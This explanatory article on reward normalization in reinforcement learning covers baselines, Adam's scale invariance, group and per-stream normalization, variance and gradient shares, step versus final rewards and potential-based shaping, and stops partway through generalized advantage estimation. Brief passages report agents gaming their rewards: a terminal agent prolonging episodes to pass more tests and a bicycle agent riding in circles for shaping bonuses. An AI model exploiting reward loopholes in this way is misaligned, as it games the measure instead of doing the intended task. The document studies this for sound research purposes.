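# Reward normalization and the real weight of sparse and dense rewards

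## What happens to a reward before it changes a policy?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a rule or a judge scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-rewarded behavior more likely. Many training runs use several rewards at once. For example, a language model learning to program may earn one reward when its code passes a test suite and another from a grader for the code's quality. Engineers usually multiply each reward by a coefficient and add the results.

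The coefficients are an unreliable guide to how much each reward matters. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia paper on training with several rewards, found that changing the coefficients did not always produce the intended behavior when one objective was much easier than another. One cause, according to *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, is that a reward with high variance can dominate the sum even when the other rewards have substantial weight. A reward goes through several steps of arithmetic before it changes a model. Some of these steps, known together as reward normalization, are meant to rescale the numbers, and others rescale them as a side effect.

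### Policies, returns and advantages

The policy is the system under training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt, and many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. The return is the total reward from some moment $t$ to the end of the episode,

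$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because what matters there is the finished answer and not the single word.

Policy-gradient methods work out which small change to the model's parameters would raise the expected return, and then make it. For a prompt $x$ and a sampled answer $y$, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, write the basic formula as

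$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $J$ for the expected return, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $R$ for the return of this answer. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable. The factor in front of it sets the size and sign of the step in that direction.

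The number $b$ is the baseline. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided it does not depend on the answer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the short proof. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so a push of equal strength on every answer, weighted by how often each occurs, comes to

$$\sum_y b\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

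The baseline changes how noisy the updates are. If one answer earns 100 and another 101, an update without a baseline pushes the model hard toward whichever answer it sampled. With a baseline of 100.5, the update pushes gently away from the first answer and toward the second.

An action's advantage is how much better or worse it does than the policy does on average in the same situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines it as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ overall. In practice, training code has to estimate the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network to predict $V$. Other methods sample a group of answers to the same prompt and use the group's average reward as the baseline.

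Only differences in reward between answers affect the policy, so the average update depends on the spread of the rewards, not their level. For example, if a grader marks answers from 0 to 10, adding 90 to every mark leaves the average update unchanged.

### A rare test and a steady grader

A sparse reward is zero or absent on most episodes or steps. A dense reward gives graded feedback on most of them. The simplest way to use one of each is the blend

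$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$$

in which $r_1$ and $r_2$ are two reward streams and $w_1$ and $w_2$ their nominal coefficients.

Suppose a model writes 8 programs per prompt. A test suite gives each program 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and 2% of the programs pass. A grader also scores every program, independently of the tests, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. The coefficients are 0.8 for the tests and 0.2 for the grader, so the tests nominally count four times as much.

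A reward that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which for 2% is 0.14. Once multiplied by their coefficients, the tests have a spread of 0.112 and the grader 0.05. The ratio is now 2.24 to 1, and no normalization has happened yet. (Lambert observes that sparse rewards make returns noisier, since the values sit at 0 or 1 instead of clustering. That is true of a test with a middling pass rate. For a very rare one the spread is large next to its mean, 0.14 against 0.02, but small in absolute terms.)

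The spread is also very uneven across groups. The chance that all 8 programs fail is $0.98^8$, or about 85%. In those groups, every program gets the same zero from the tests, so the coefficient of 0.8 has no effect and the model learns only from the grader.

### One reward on its way to the policy

Suppose one program in a group of eight passes, with a grader score of 0.6, and the other seven fail, with grader scores that average 0.5. The passing program's blended reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The failing programs' blended rewards average 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

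The rewards are first summed over time. This has no effect here, because both rewards arrive together at the end and $\gamma$ is 1. In a longer task with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps after the action that earned it would count for 37% of its original value.

The next step is to subtract the baseline, which is the group's average reward of about 0.20. This leaves the passing program an advantage of 0.72, of which 0.70 comes from the tests and less than 0.02 from the grader. In a group with no passing program, a program that the grader scores at 0.75 against an average of 0.5 has an advantage of 0.05, all of it from the grader. Strictly, this baseline depends on the answer, because it includes the program's own reward. Lambert works out that this shrinks every advantage by the same factor, here 7/8, compared with using the average of the other seven programs as the baseline.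 The balance between the tests and the grader therefore doesn't change.

Most training code then divides by some measure of scale. The blend's standard deviation over all programs is about 0.123. Dividing by it turns 0.72 into 5.8 and 0.05 into 0.4, increasing both by the same factor.

Clipping, which cuts off values beyond a limit, can shrink a rare, large reward while leaving small, frequent ones unchanged. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) examined the standard PPO code and found steps that the original paper on the algorithm barely described or left out. The code divided rewards by a running scale and then clipped them, usually at plus or minus 5 or 10. The study concluded that many of the code-level additions were necessary for PPO to reach its reported performance. In the example, before any baseline is applied, dividing by 0.123 would turn the passing program's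 reward of 0.92 into 7.5, and a limit of 5 would remove a third of it. A failing program's 0.10 would become 0.8, which is well below the limit.

PPO also clips the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction, the answer stops contributing to the gradient. The limit is the same whether the advantage is 5.8 or 0.4. This clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, when the ratio is exactly 1, and Lambert says one to four updates per batch is common. Its effect on the balance between sparse and dense rewards therefore depends on how many times the code reuses each batch.

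The same PPO code also caps the norm of the full gradient. If the gradient exceeds the cap, the code scales every component down by the same factor, which preserves the gradient's direction. But updates that contain a rare success tend to have larger gradients, so the cap shrinks them more often than updates driven by the grader alone.

### Why the optimizer cancels a common scale

The optimizer is the rule that converts a gradient into a change of parameters. Most language-model training uses Adam or its close variant AdamW. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define it, the method keeps two running averages for every parameter, $\hat m$ of recent gradients and $\hat v$ of their squares, and moves the parameter by

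$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiply every gradient by $c$ and $\hat m$ grows by $c$ while $\hat v$ grows by $c^2$. After the square root the two cancel, if $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

The gradient for a blend of two reward streams is $w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients that each stream would produce alone. Only the relative size of the rewards affects training, so coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 train the model in the same way as 8 and 2, or 80 and 20, but differently from 0.8 and 0.4.

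The invariance also applies to each parameter separately, since each has its own $\hat v$. If the tests and the grader affected entirely separate parameters, Adam would cancel $w_1$ and $w_2$ separately and the coefficients would have no effect. In a real network, the two gradients mostly affect the same parameters, so the ratio of the coefficients still matters.

*Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on low-precision training, states formally that this cancellation requires $\varepsilon$ to be zero and the rescaling to stay constant throughout training. With Kingma and Ba's default settings, $\hat m$ averages over roughly the last 10 updates and $\hat v$ over roughly the last 1,000, so if rewards suddenly grow tenfold, the steps are too large until $\hat v$ catches up. Kingma and Ba give the extreme case, a parameter whose gradient has been zero at every update except the current one. Its step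 can reach about 3.2 times $\alpha$ under the defaults, whereas steps are ordinarily no larger than roughly $\alpha$. A parameter affected only by a passed test would come close to that case.

The constant $\varepsilon$ matters when gradients are very small. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) studied a training objective that damps its own gradients, and reports that Adam largely undid the damping at the default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the step depend more on the gradient's size. Language-model training can come near this regime even at the default. Mukherjee and colleagues measured AdamW's effective learning rate, $\alpha / (\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon)$, for each parameter in a coding run with $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, and found values from about 0.1 to 100. Since $10^{-6}/10^{-8}$ is 100, the parameters at the top of that range have gradients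 so small that $\varepsilon$ makes up most of the divisor, and larger rewards do produce larger steps for them.

Any term in the training objective that does not scale with the rewards is another exception. A common example is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which many implementations add separately. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes that penalty ten times weaker relative to the rewards, whatever the optimizer.

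Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not cancel the scale of the rewards. It moves each parameter by the learning rate times the gradient, so multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD matched AdamW in reinforcement learning on language models, but at a learning rate of 0.1 against AdamW's 0.000001. In their sweep, SGD learning rates of 0.1 and 1 ended at similar rewards, 0.01 fell behind, and 10 made training collapse. With SGD, the overall scale of the rewards therefore matters as well as their ratio.

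### One divisor for all, one per group, one per stream

Because a common factor mostly disappears, the effect of a normalization step depends on which numbers share a divisor.

Dividing all the data by the same number preserves the balance between streams. In the running example, the weighted spreads of 0.112 and 0.05 keep their ratio of 2.24 whether the code divides both by 0.123 or by 7. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves a version of this for its own update rule: normalizing advantages over a whole batch leads to the same optimal policy as not normalizing them. The guarantee applies only within a single batch, because the divisor can change between batches. In a batch of 16 prompts, or 128 programs, there is a 7.5% chance that no program passes. The standard deviation then falls from around 0.12 to 0.05, and the grader's advantages are about two and a half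 times as large as usual.

When each group has its own divisor, as in the popular method GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the division changes how much each group counts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group of answers with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the two sets of advantages identical, although the answers in the first group differ ten times as much in quality. In a diagnostic experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and graded rewards, leaving out the division gave faster improvement and a higher peak reward.

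*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the minibatch's, and not dividing at all, and found no significant difference. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks for reasoning models, found a clear advantage for a batch-wide standard deviation over a group-level one. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) explains why the choice may matter little when rewards are only pass or fail. In a group of at most 16 answers with mixed results, the standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.5, so the divisor varies by a factor of about two. Blending in a grader's score removes that lower limit, because a group with no passing program is still divided by the small spread in the grader's scores. Groups in which only the grader's scores vary then gain weight relative to groups in which the test results vary too. A per-group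 divisor can therefore shift the balance between streams, even though it treats them alike within any one group.

Giving each reward stream its own divisor directly changes the balance between them. Dividing the test results by 0.14 and the grader's scores by 0.25 gives both a standard deviation of 1. After weighting, their spreads are 0.8 and 0.2, the four-to-one ratio that the coefficients specify. Liu and colleagues' method combines all three kinds of divisor. It normalizes each reward separately within each group, applies the coefficients, adds up the results, and divides the sums by one number for the whole batch.

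## How can a reward's real influence be measured?

In the programming example, the tests have four times the grader's coefficient but only 2.24 times its weighted spread. These are two ways to compare the rewards' influence, and there are others. A reward's nominal coefficient is its weight as written in the blend. Its variance share is the fraction of the blended reward's variance it accounts for, and its gradient share is the fraction of the policy update it accounts for. A more direct test is to remove the reward, train again and compare how the two policies behave. These four measures can differ greatly for the same reward.

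### Variance share

For a blend $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, the variance share of stream $k$ is

$$\frac{w_k \operatorname{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

The covariance in the numerator measures how much $r_k$ and the blended reward $R$ rise and fall together. The shares add up to 1 because the weighted streams add up to $R$ and the covariance of $R$ with itself is its variance. A share is negative if the stream tends to fall when $R$ rises.

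The formula is familiar in finance. *On a capital allocation principle coherent with the Solvency 2 standard formula* (2018) lists it as a way for insurers to divide the capital they hold among separate risks. It is a case of the Euler principle, which *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) recommends partly because the contributions add up to the total. For rewards, the principle means that a stream's variance share also measures how sensitive the blend's standard deviation is to that stream's coefficient. If the share is 30%, raising the coefficient by 1% raises the standard deviation by about 0.3%.

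In the running example, the tests have a weighted variance of 0.8² × 0.0196 = 0.0125 and the grader has 0.2² × 0.0625 = 0.0025. Because the two are independent, their variances add up to 0.0150, and the tests account for 83% of that total. This is close to the nominal 80% only by coincidence. With the same coefficients, the tests' share would be 34% at a pass rate of 0.2% and 98% at a pass rate of 50%. These shares are calculated before any group normalization, which changes the balance again.

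Only variance among answers to the same prompt counts. A grader that gives 0.9 to every answer on an easy prompt and 0.3 to every answer on a hard one produces scores that vary widely across the dataset, but the baseline removes all of that variance. The 83% figure assumes that every prompt has the same 2% pass rate. If the model instead passes half the time on 4% of the prompts and never on the rest, the overall pass rate is still 2%, but the average variance within a prompt falls from 0.0196 to 0.01, and the tests' share falls to 72%.

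### Gradient share

The gradient share compares each stream's own gradient $g_k$ with the blend's gradient $g = \sum_k w_k g_k$:

$$\frac{w_k \langle g_k, g\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

The inner product $\langle g_k, g\rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other. A small step of plain gradient ascent with learning rate $\alpha$ raises the expected blended reward by about $\alpha\lVert g\rVert^2$, and $\alpha w_k \langle g_k, g\rangle$ of that rise comes through stream $k$. These contributions sum to the whole rise, so the shares sum to 1. A stream with a positive coefficient has a negative share when the update lowers its expected reward. Adam steps in a somewhat different direction $d$, so stream $k$'s share becomes $w_k\langle g_k, d\rangle / \langle g, d\rangle$.

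Some researchers compare only the lengths of the gradients. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, adds the length of the reward's gradient to the length of the gradient from penalties that don't depend on the reward, then calculates the penalties' share of the total. This share is always between 0 and 1, but it is the same whether the two gradients reinforce or cancel each other.

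The policy-gradient formula multiplies each answer's direction by its reward minus the baseline, so if a stream's rewards barely vary, $g_k$ must be small. If they vary a lot, $g_k$ can still be small, because the directions for different answers may cancel. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate $p$, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that the gradient is approximately proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average direction for passing answers and the average direction for failing ones. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the reward's variance, but the difference in directions depends on the network and can't be determined from reward statistics alone.

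The factor $p(1-p)$ also explains why a large coefficient may not give a rare reward much of the gradient. *CompoWorld* (2026) trains agents against checklists and weights each requirement by how often the agent misses it, roughly $1-p$, with a minimum so that no requirement drops out. Ignoring the minimum, a requirement that the agent meets 2% of the time gets a coefficient of 0.98, and one met half the time gets 0.5. Multiplying these by the variances gives 0.019 and 0.125. The easier requirement therefore still has 6.5 times as much influence, unless the directions offset the difference.

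### Equal variance, unequal gradients

A bandit, a problem with one decision and no later steps, is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a policy chooses among three answers and receives two rewards with equal coefficients.

| Answer | Probability | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0 | 0.141 |
| B | 0.49 | 0 | −0.141 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |

Both rewards have a variance of 0.0196, and they are uncorrelated, so each has a variance share of 50%. The policy has one parameter per answer and converts the three parameters to probabilities with a softmax, so the gradient for each parameter is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The sparse reward's gradient is (−0.0098, −0.0098, 0.0196), with a length of 0.024. The dense reward's gradient is (0.0693, −0.0693, 0), with a length of 0.098. The two gradients are at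 right angles, so their shares are proportional to their squared lengths, which gives 6% for the sparse reward and 94% for the dense reward.

The coefficients still determine where this policy ends up if training continues for long enough. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), citing an earlier proof, notes that exact gradient ascent on a softmax bandit always converges to the action with the largest expected reward, provided every action starts with some probability. Answer C has the highest blended reward, so the policy would eventually settle on C, the answer the sparse reward favors. But real runs stop after a limited number of updates and learn only from the answers they sample. *MO-GRPO* (2025) tested a 50-action bandit with three rewards whose variances were 10, 1 and 0.1, sampling eight actions at a time. GRPO learned the two lower-variance rewards slowly or not at all, as did a variant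 that skips the division by the group's standard deviation.

The two shares differ because the update is measured by the change in the parameters. Natural policy gradient instead measures it by the change in the answers' probabilities. For a softmax policy with one parameter per answer, the gradient share then equals the variance share exactly, which is 50% for each reward in the example. But the method requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls impractical for large language models.

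Large models show similar gaps. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on several tasks at once with GRPO, which rescales the rewards in each group to a common spread. The squared gradient length was up to 15 times as large for programming as for competition mathematics, and up to 33 times as large for basic arithmetic as for harder mathematics. Within a task, larger advantages went with larger gradients, but differences in advantages did not explain the gaps between tasks. The study compared separate tasks rather than several rewards for the same answers, but the gradients add up in the same way.

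Arithmetic had the largest gradients of the three mathematics tasks but the smallest gains in the second half of training, so large gradients did not mean fast learning either. When Wu and colleagues trained more often on tasks with large gradients, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the three tasks fell from 69.7% to 66.0%. A task's gradient share measures how much of the current update comes from that task, and a task can account for most of the update even when the model has little left to learn from it.

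Computer-vision researchers encountered this problem earlier. In *GradNorm* (2017), Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues trained one network on two similar tasks whose outputs differed in scale by a factor of 100. With equal coefficients, the larger-scale task kept the network from learning the other. Their method measures the length of each task's weighted gradient, usually at the last layer the tasks share, and adjusts the coefficients to bring the lengths closer together. It allows longer gradients for tasks that are learning slowly. Compared with equal coefficients, the method reduced errors on photographs of rooms in estimating depth, recognizing objects and finding the orientation of surfaces, though the depth error fell only from 0.944 to 0.925 meters.

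One reward can dominate another even when their gradients point in similar directions. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed separate gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness while training a 4-billion-parameter model. The two gradients were broadly aligned for most of the run. Partly equalizing their lengths raised the average helpfulness score from 5.21 to 5.59, while the component that resolves conflicts between them contributed only 0.03.

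### Removing a reward

Training a second policy without one of the rewards measures that reward's influence on behavior directly, but it doubles the training required. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues at Sony AI approximate this influence without retraining. They define a reward's ideal influence in a given situation as the distance between the actions the best policy would take with and without that reward. To estimate it, their agent learns a separate prediction of future reward for each reward component. They then compare the direction in which the full prediction would push the current action with the direction when one component is left out.

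Because the predictions for each reward stream add up, subtracting the gradient without one stream from the full gradient leaves only the omitted stream's gradient. The approximation therefore measures the length of that gradient with respect to the action, not the network's parameters. It is never negative, and it cannot show that two rewards cancel.

MacGlashan and colleagues applied it to a simulated lunar lander with a sparse reward for landing and several dense rewards for position, angle and speed. The landing reward had almost no influence early in training, while the dense rewards had a large influence throughout. In another simulation, where a two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles, the penalty for falling dominated at first and the robot tended to stand still. Starting the penalty's coefficient at 0.01 and gradually raising it to 1 made the robot move forward sooner, which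 suggests that the penalty was a real cause of the standing still, as the measure had indicated.

### Constant, duplicate, opposed and random rewards

The measures give clearly different results for some simple blends. In the table, the tests have the same coefficient (0.8) and pass rate (2%) as before, and the opposed rewards are a separate blend.

| Reward | Nominal coefficient | Variance share | Gradient share | Effect of removing it |
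|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant, added to the tests | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | None |
| One of two identical graders, added to the tests | 0.2 | 22% | Equal to the other grader's | The other grader remains |
| The weaker of two exactly opposed rewards | 0.5, against 1 | −100% | −100% | Almost none under Adam |
| A coin flip worth +1 or −1, added to the tests | 0.2 | 76% | 0% on average | Less noise |

The baseline removes the constant, whatever its coefficient. Two identical graders act as one grader with a coefficient of 0.4. Doubling the coefficient quadruples the weighted variance, so the graders' joint share rises from 17% to 44%. Two independent graders with the same spread would reach only about 28%. Adding several graders that mostly agree therefore increases their combined weight by more than the number of graders suggests. Removal tests, by contrast, can understate the influence of duplicate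 graders. If the two graders were the only rewards in the blend, removing either one would change almost nothing under Adam, although each has a share of 50%.

In the case of opposed rewards, one stream might reward long answers while another, half as strong, penalizes length by the same rule. The blend still favors long answers, and the shares are 200% and −100%. Removing the penalty only doubles the blend's scale, and Adam cancels that change. Removing the stronger reward reverses what the model learns. If the two were equally strong, the blended reward would be constant and calculating the shares would require dividing by zero.

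The variance share is most misleading for the coin flip. The flip has a weighted variance of 0.04, against 0.0125 for the tests, but it favors no answer over another, so its expected gradient is zero. A reward's variance comes from differences between answers and from differences between repeated scores of the same answer. Only differences between answers can help a policy learn which answers are better. Scoring each answer twice, independently, and taking the covariance between the two scores isolates the variance due to those differences.

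This distinction matters for methods that treat variance as a sign of useful information. For example, *DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to rewards with higher variance within a group, on the grounds that they provide a stronger learning signal. That rule would give an erratic grader more weight than a consistent one.

Noise also distorts estimates of the gradient share. Wu and colleagues point out that the squared length of a batch's gradient is on average larger than the true value, by a large amount because language models have so many parameters. They split each batch in half and take the inner product of the two halves' gradients, so that the independent noise averages out. The same method works for the numerator of the gradient share. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, shows that gradient noise is proportional to the variance of the reward, so without this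 method the estimate can end up close to the variance share. It would then attribute a large part of the update to the coin flip.

Even a reward with no expected gradient can change a model. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with a coin flip as the only reward. The advantages average to zero, but the clipping in the algorithm made the models' answers less varied, and accuracy sometimes improved. The researchers argue that clipping does not cause the improvement, and propose that random rewards harm accurate models less because those models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded.

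Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether that was a sufficient explanation. They trained an earlier and a later checkpoint of one model on identical answers with identical random rewards, repeating the experiment 16 times. On answers written by the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models. Results varied widely between runs. On answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80%. A single removal experiment could therefore make a reward that contains no information appear to have a large effect.

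### Reward variance and the speed of learning

For rewards that do depend on the answer, low variance limits how quickly a policy can learn. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero when its rewards have a small standard deviation, even if the policy is far from optimal. Adam does not solve this because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. By the same reasoning, a low-variance reward within a blend contributes little compared with rewards that vary more.

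Razin and colleagues extended this result from a single update to the length of training. Let $t$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount, and $V$ the variance of the training reward under the initial policy, averaged over the prompts. For gradient ascent with very small steps and exact gradients, they proved that

$$t \geq \frac{C}{V^{1/3}}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the increase, the maximum answer length, the penalty for drifting from the original model and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. If $C$ stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, since the gradient might grow quickly. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, which rules out a rapid recovery.

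The bound applies to an increase in any reward, including a true objective that the training reward only approximates. Training can therefore be slow with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, all normalized to the same scale. A separate, high-quality reward model served as the true objective. One of the training reward models ranked answers exactly as the true objective did but with smaller differences between their scores, which reduced its variance to 0.11. The others ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true objective significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple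 of passes through the data, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true objective, which had a variance of 0.26.

After one pass, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in the true objective. An average of variance and accuracy correlated better with the increase in the true objective, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to have low variance. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true objective did not increase correspondingly.

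By contrast, *MMR1* proves that, for a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the reward variance. The theorem assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the prompt and the answer, which excludes the coin flip. The improvement is in the training reward, which may or may not be worth pursuing.

Multiplying a reward by a constant $c$ multiplies its variance by $c^2$, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this scaling did not change the pattern of their results. They warn that when the true gradient is very small, noise may dominate the gradient estimate, and scaling up the reward amplifies the noise too. Raising the coefficient of one stream in a blend shifts the balance toward that stream, but also amplifies its noise.

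## Does a reward paid at every step outweigh one paid at the end?

In the examples so far, the test result and the grader's score both arrived at the end of an answer. Many tasks pay one reward along the way and another at the finish, so their balance also depends on time. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, earns 0.01 at each, and earns 1 more at the last step if it succeeds. Without discounting, the step rewards add up to 2, twice the final reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a success is worth $0.99^{199}$, or about 0.135, as seen from the first step. The step rewards are worth

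$$0.01\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{199}) = 1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.866$$

which is more than six times as much. The gap narrows as the episode goes on. With 100 steps left the values are 0.63 for the step rewards and 0.37 for the final one, and over the last 69 steps the final reward is the larger.

These totals say little about influence, because only differences between actions change the policy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, split an action's advantage by delay. They define a response function

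$$\chi(l; s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t]$$

which is how much taking action $a_t$ changes the expected reward $l$ steps later. The advantage is the sum of $\gamma^l \chi$ over all delays. If the agent earns 0.01 per step whatever it does, and every episode lasts 200 steps, $\chi$ is zero for that stream at every delay. The stream supplies most of the discounted return and has no influence on the average update. At most it adds noise, for instance if the network that predicts $V$, called the critic, has no information about how many steps remain.

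Discounting changes the balance between rewards that depend on actions. If the first action raises the chance of final success by 10 percentage points, its advantage is 0.0135 after discounting. An action that raises its own step's reward from 0.01 to 0.0235 has the same advantage. Discounted to the first step, the final reward has only 1.8% of its undiscounted variance.

### When the agent can prolong the episode

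A constant step reward matters when actions affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent can either finish now for a reward of 1, or wait one step, earn 0.01 and then finish. Waiting is worth 0.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 1, so the two choices are equal. In general, waiting is better if the step reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)$ times the final reward. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the threshold falls to 0.001, and an agent that collects 0.01 per step forever earns a discounted total of 10, compared with 1 for finishing now.

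Waiting has an even greater advantage when the final reward is uncertain. If the agent can finish only through an attempt that succeeds 2% of the time, the attempt is worth 0.02, while never attempting is worth 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Per-step rewards therefore outweigh a rare final reward most easily early in training, before the agent has become good at earning it.

*T1* (2026), a project that trains language models to operate a computer terminal, rewarded agents by the number of tests they passed. This gave them a reason to keep going just to pass more tests, and in experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes repeated bonuses as more dangerous than a single bonus for reaching a milestone, although a single bonus can also change which behavior is best.

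In an older experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes the experiment in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and reduces the problem to a short row of states, where every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent gains 1 per round trip, and without discounting it can eventually earn more than 100 by going back and forth.

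### Potential-based shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified the kind of bonus that avoids such loops. Each state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. In the undiscounted bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with every step toward the goal, a step back loses the 3 that a step forward gained.

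To see what this does to the advantage, multiply the bonus by a coefficient $w$ and add up the discounted bonuses from step $t$ to the end of the episode at $T$:

$$\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^l\, w\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+l+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+l})\right] = w\gamma^{T-t}\Phi(s_T) - w\Phi(s_t)$$

Every potential in between appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, only $-w\Phi(s_t)$ remains. It depends on the state the agent is already in, not on what it does next. All action values in that state therefore shift by the same amount, and so does the state's value:

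$$Q'(s,a) - V'(s) = [Q(s,a) - w\Phi(s)] - [V(s) - w\Phi(s)] = A(s,a)$$

The exact advantage is the same at any coefficient, even 1,000. This is true for every policy, not only the best one, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, as Klassen notes. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy look best.

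In practice the coefficient still has some effect, because training code works with estimates. Let $\hat V$ be the critic's prediction. The one-step estimate of the advantage under shaping is

$$r + w\gamma\Phi(s') - w\Phi(s) + \gamma\hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

and grouping the terms by state shows that this is what an unshaped run would compute if its critic predicted $\hat V + w\Phi$. Shaping thus amounts to changing the critic's initial guess. If $w\Phi$ is close to the true values, a new critic has little left to learn. If it is far off, the advantages are wrong until the critic has corrected for it, and a larger coefficient makes the error larger. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise emphasize that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the environment's own rewards.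 On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to their coefficients than ordinary bonuses.

Later processing can also break the cancellation. If code divides rewards by a running scale that changes from one step to the next, a potential is added and subtracted at different scales, so the two terms no longer cancel. Clipping can even let the agent gain reward by going in circles again. Suppose three moves raise the potential by 3 each and a fourth lowers it by 9. If the code clips rewards to between -5 and 5, the agent gains 4 every time it goes around.

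### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO usually estimates advantages with a method that discounts late rewards a second time. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in the same 2015 paper, starts from the one-step errors of the critic,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds them up with weights that shrink over time:

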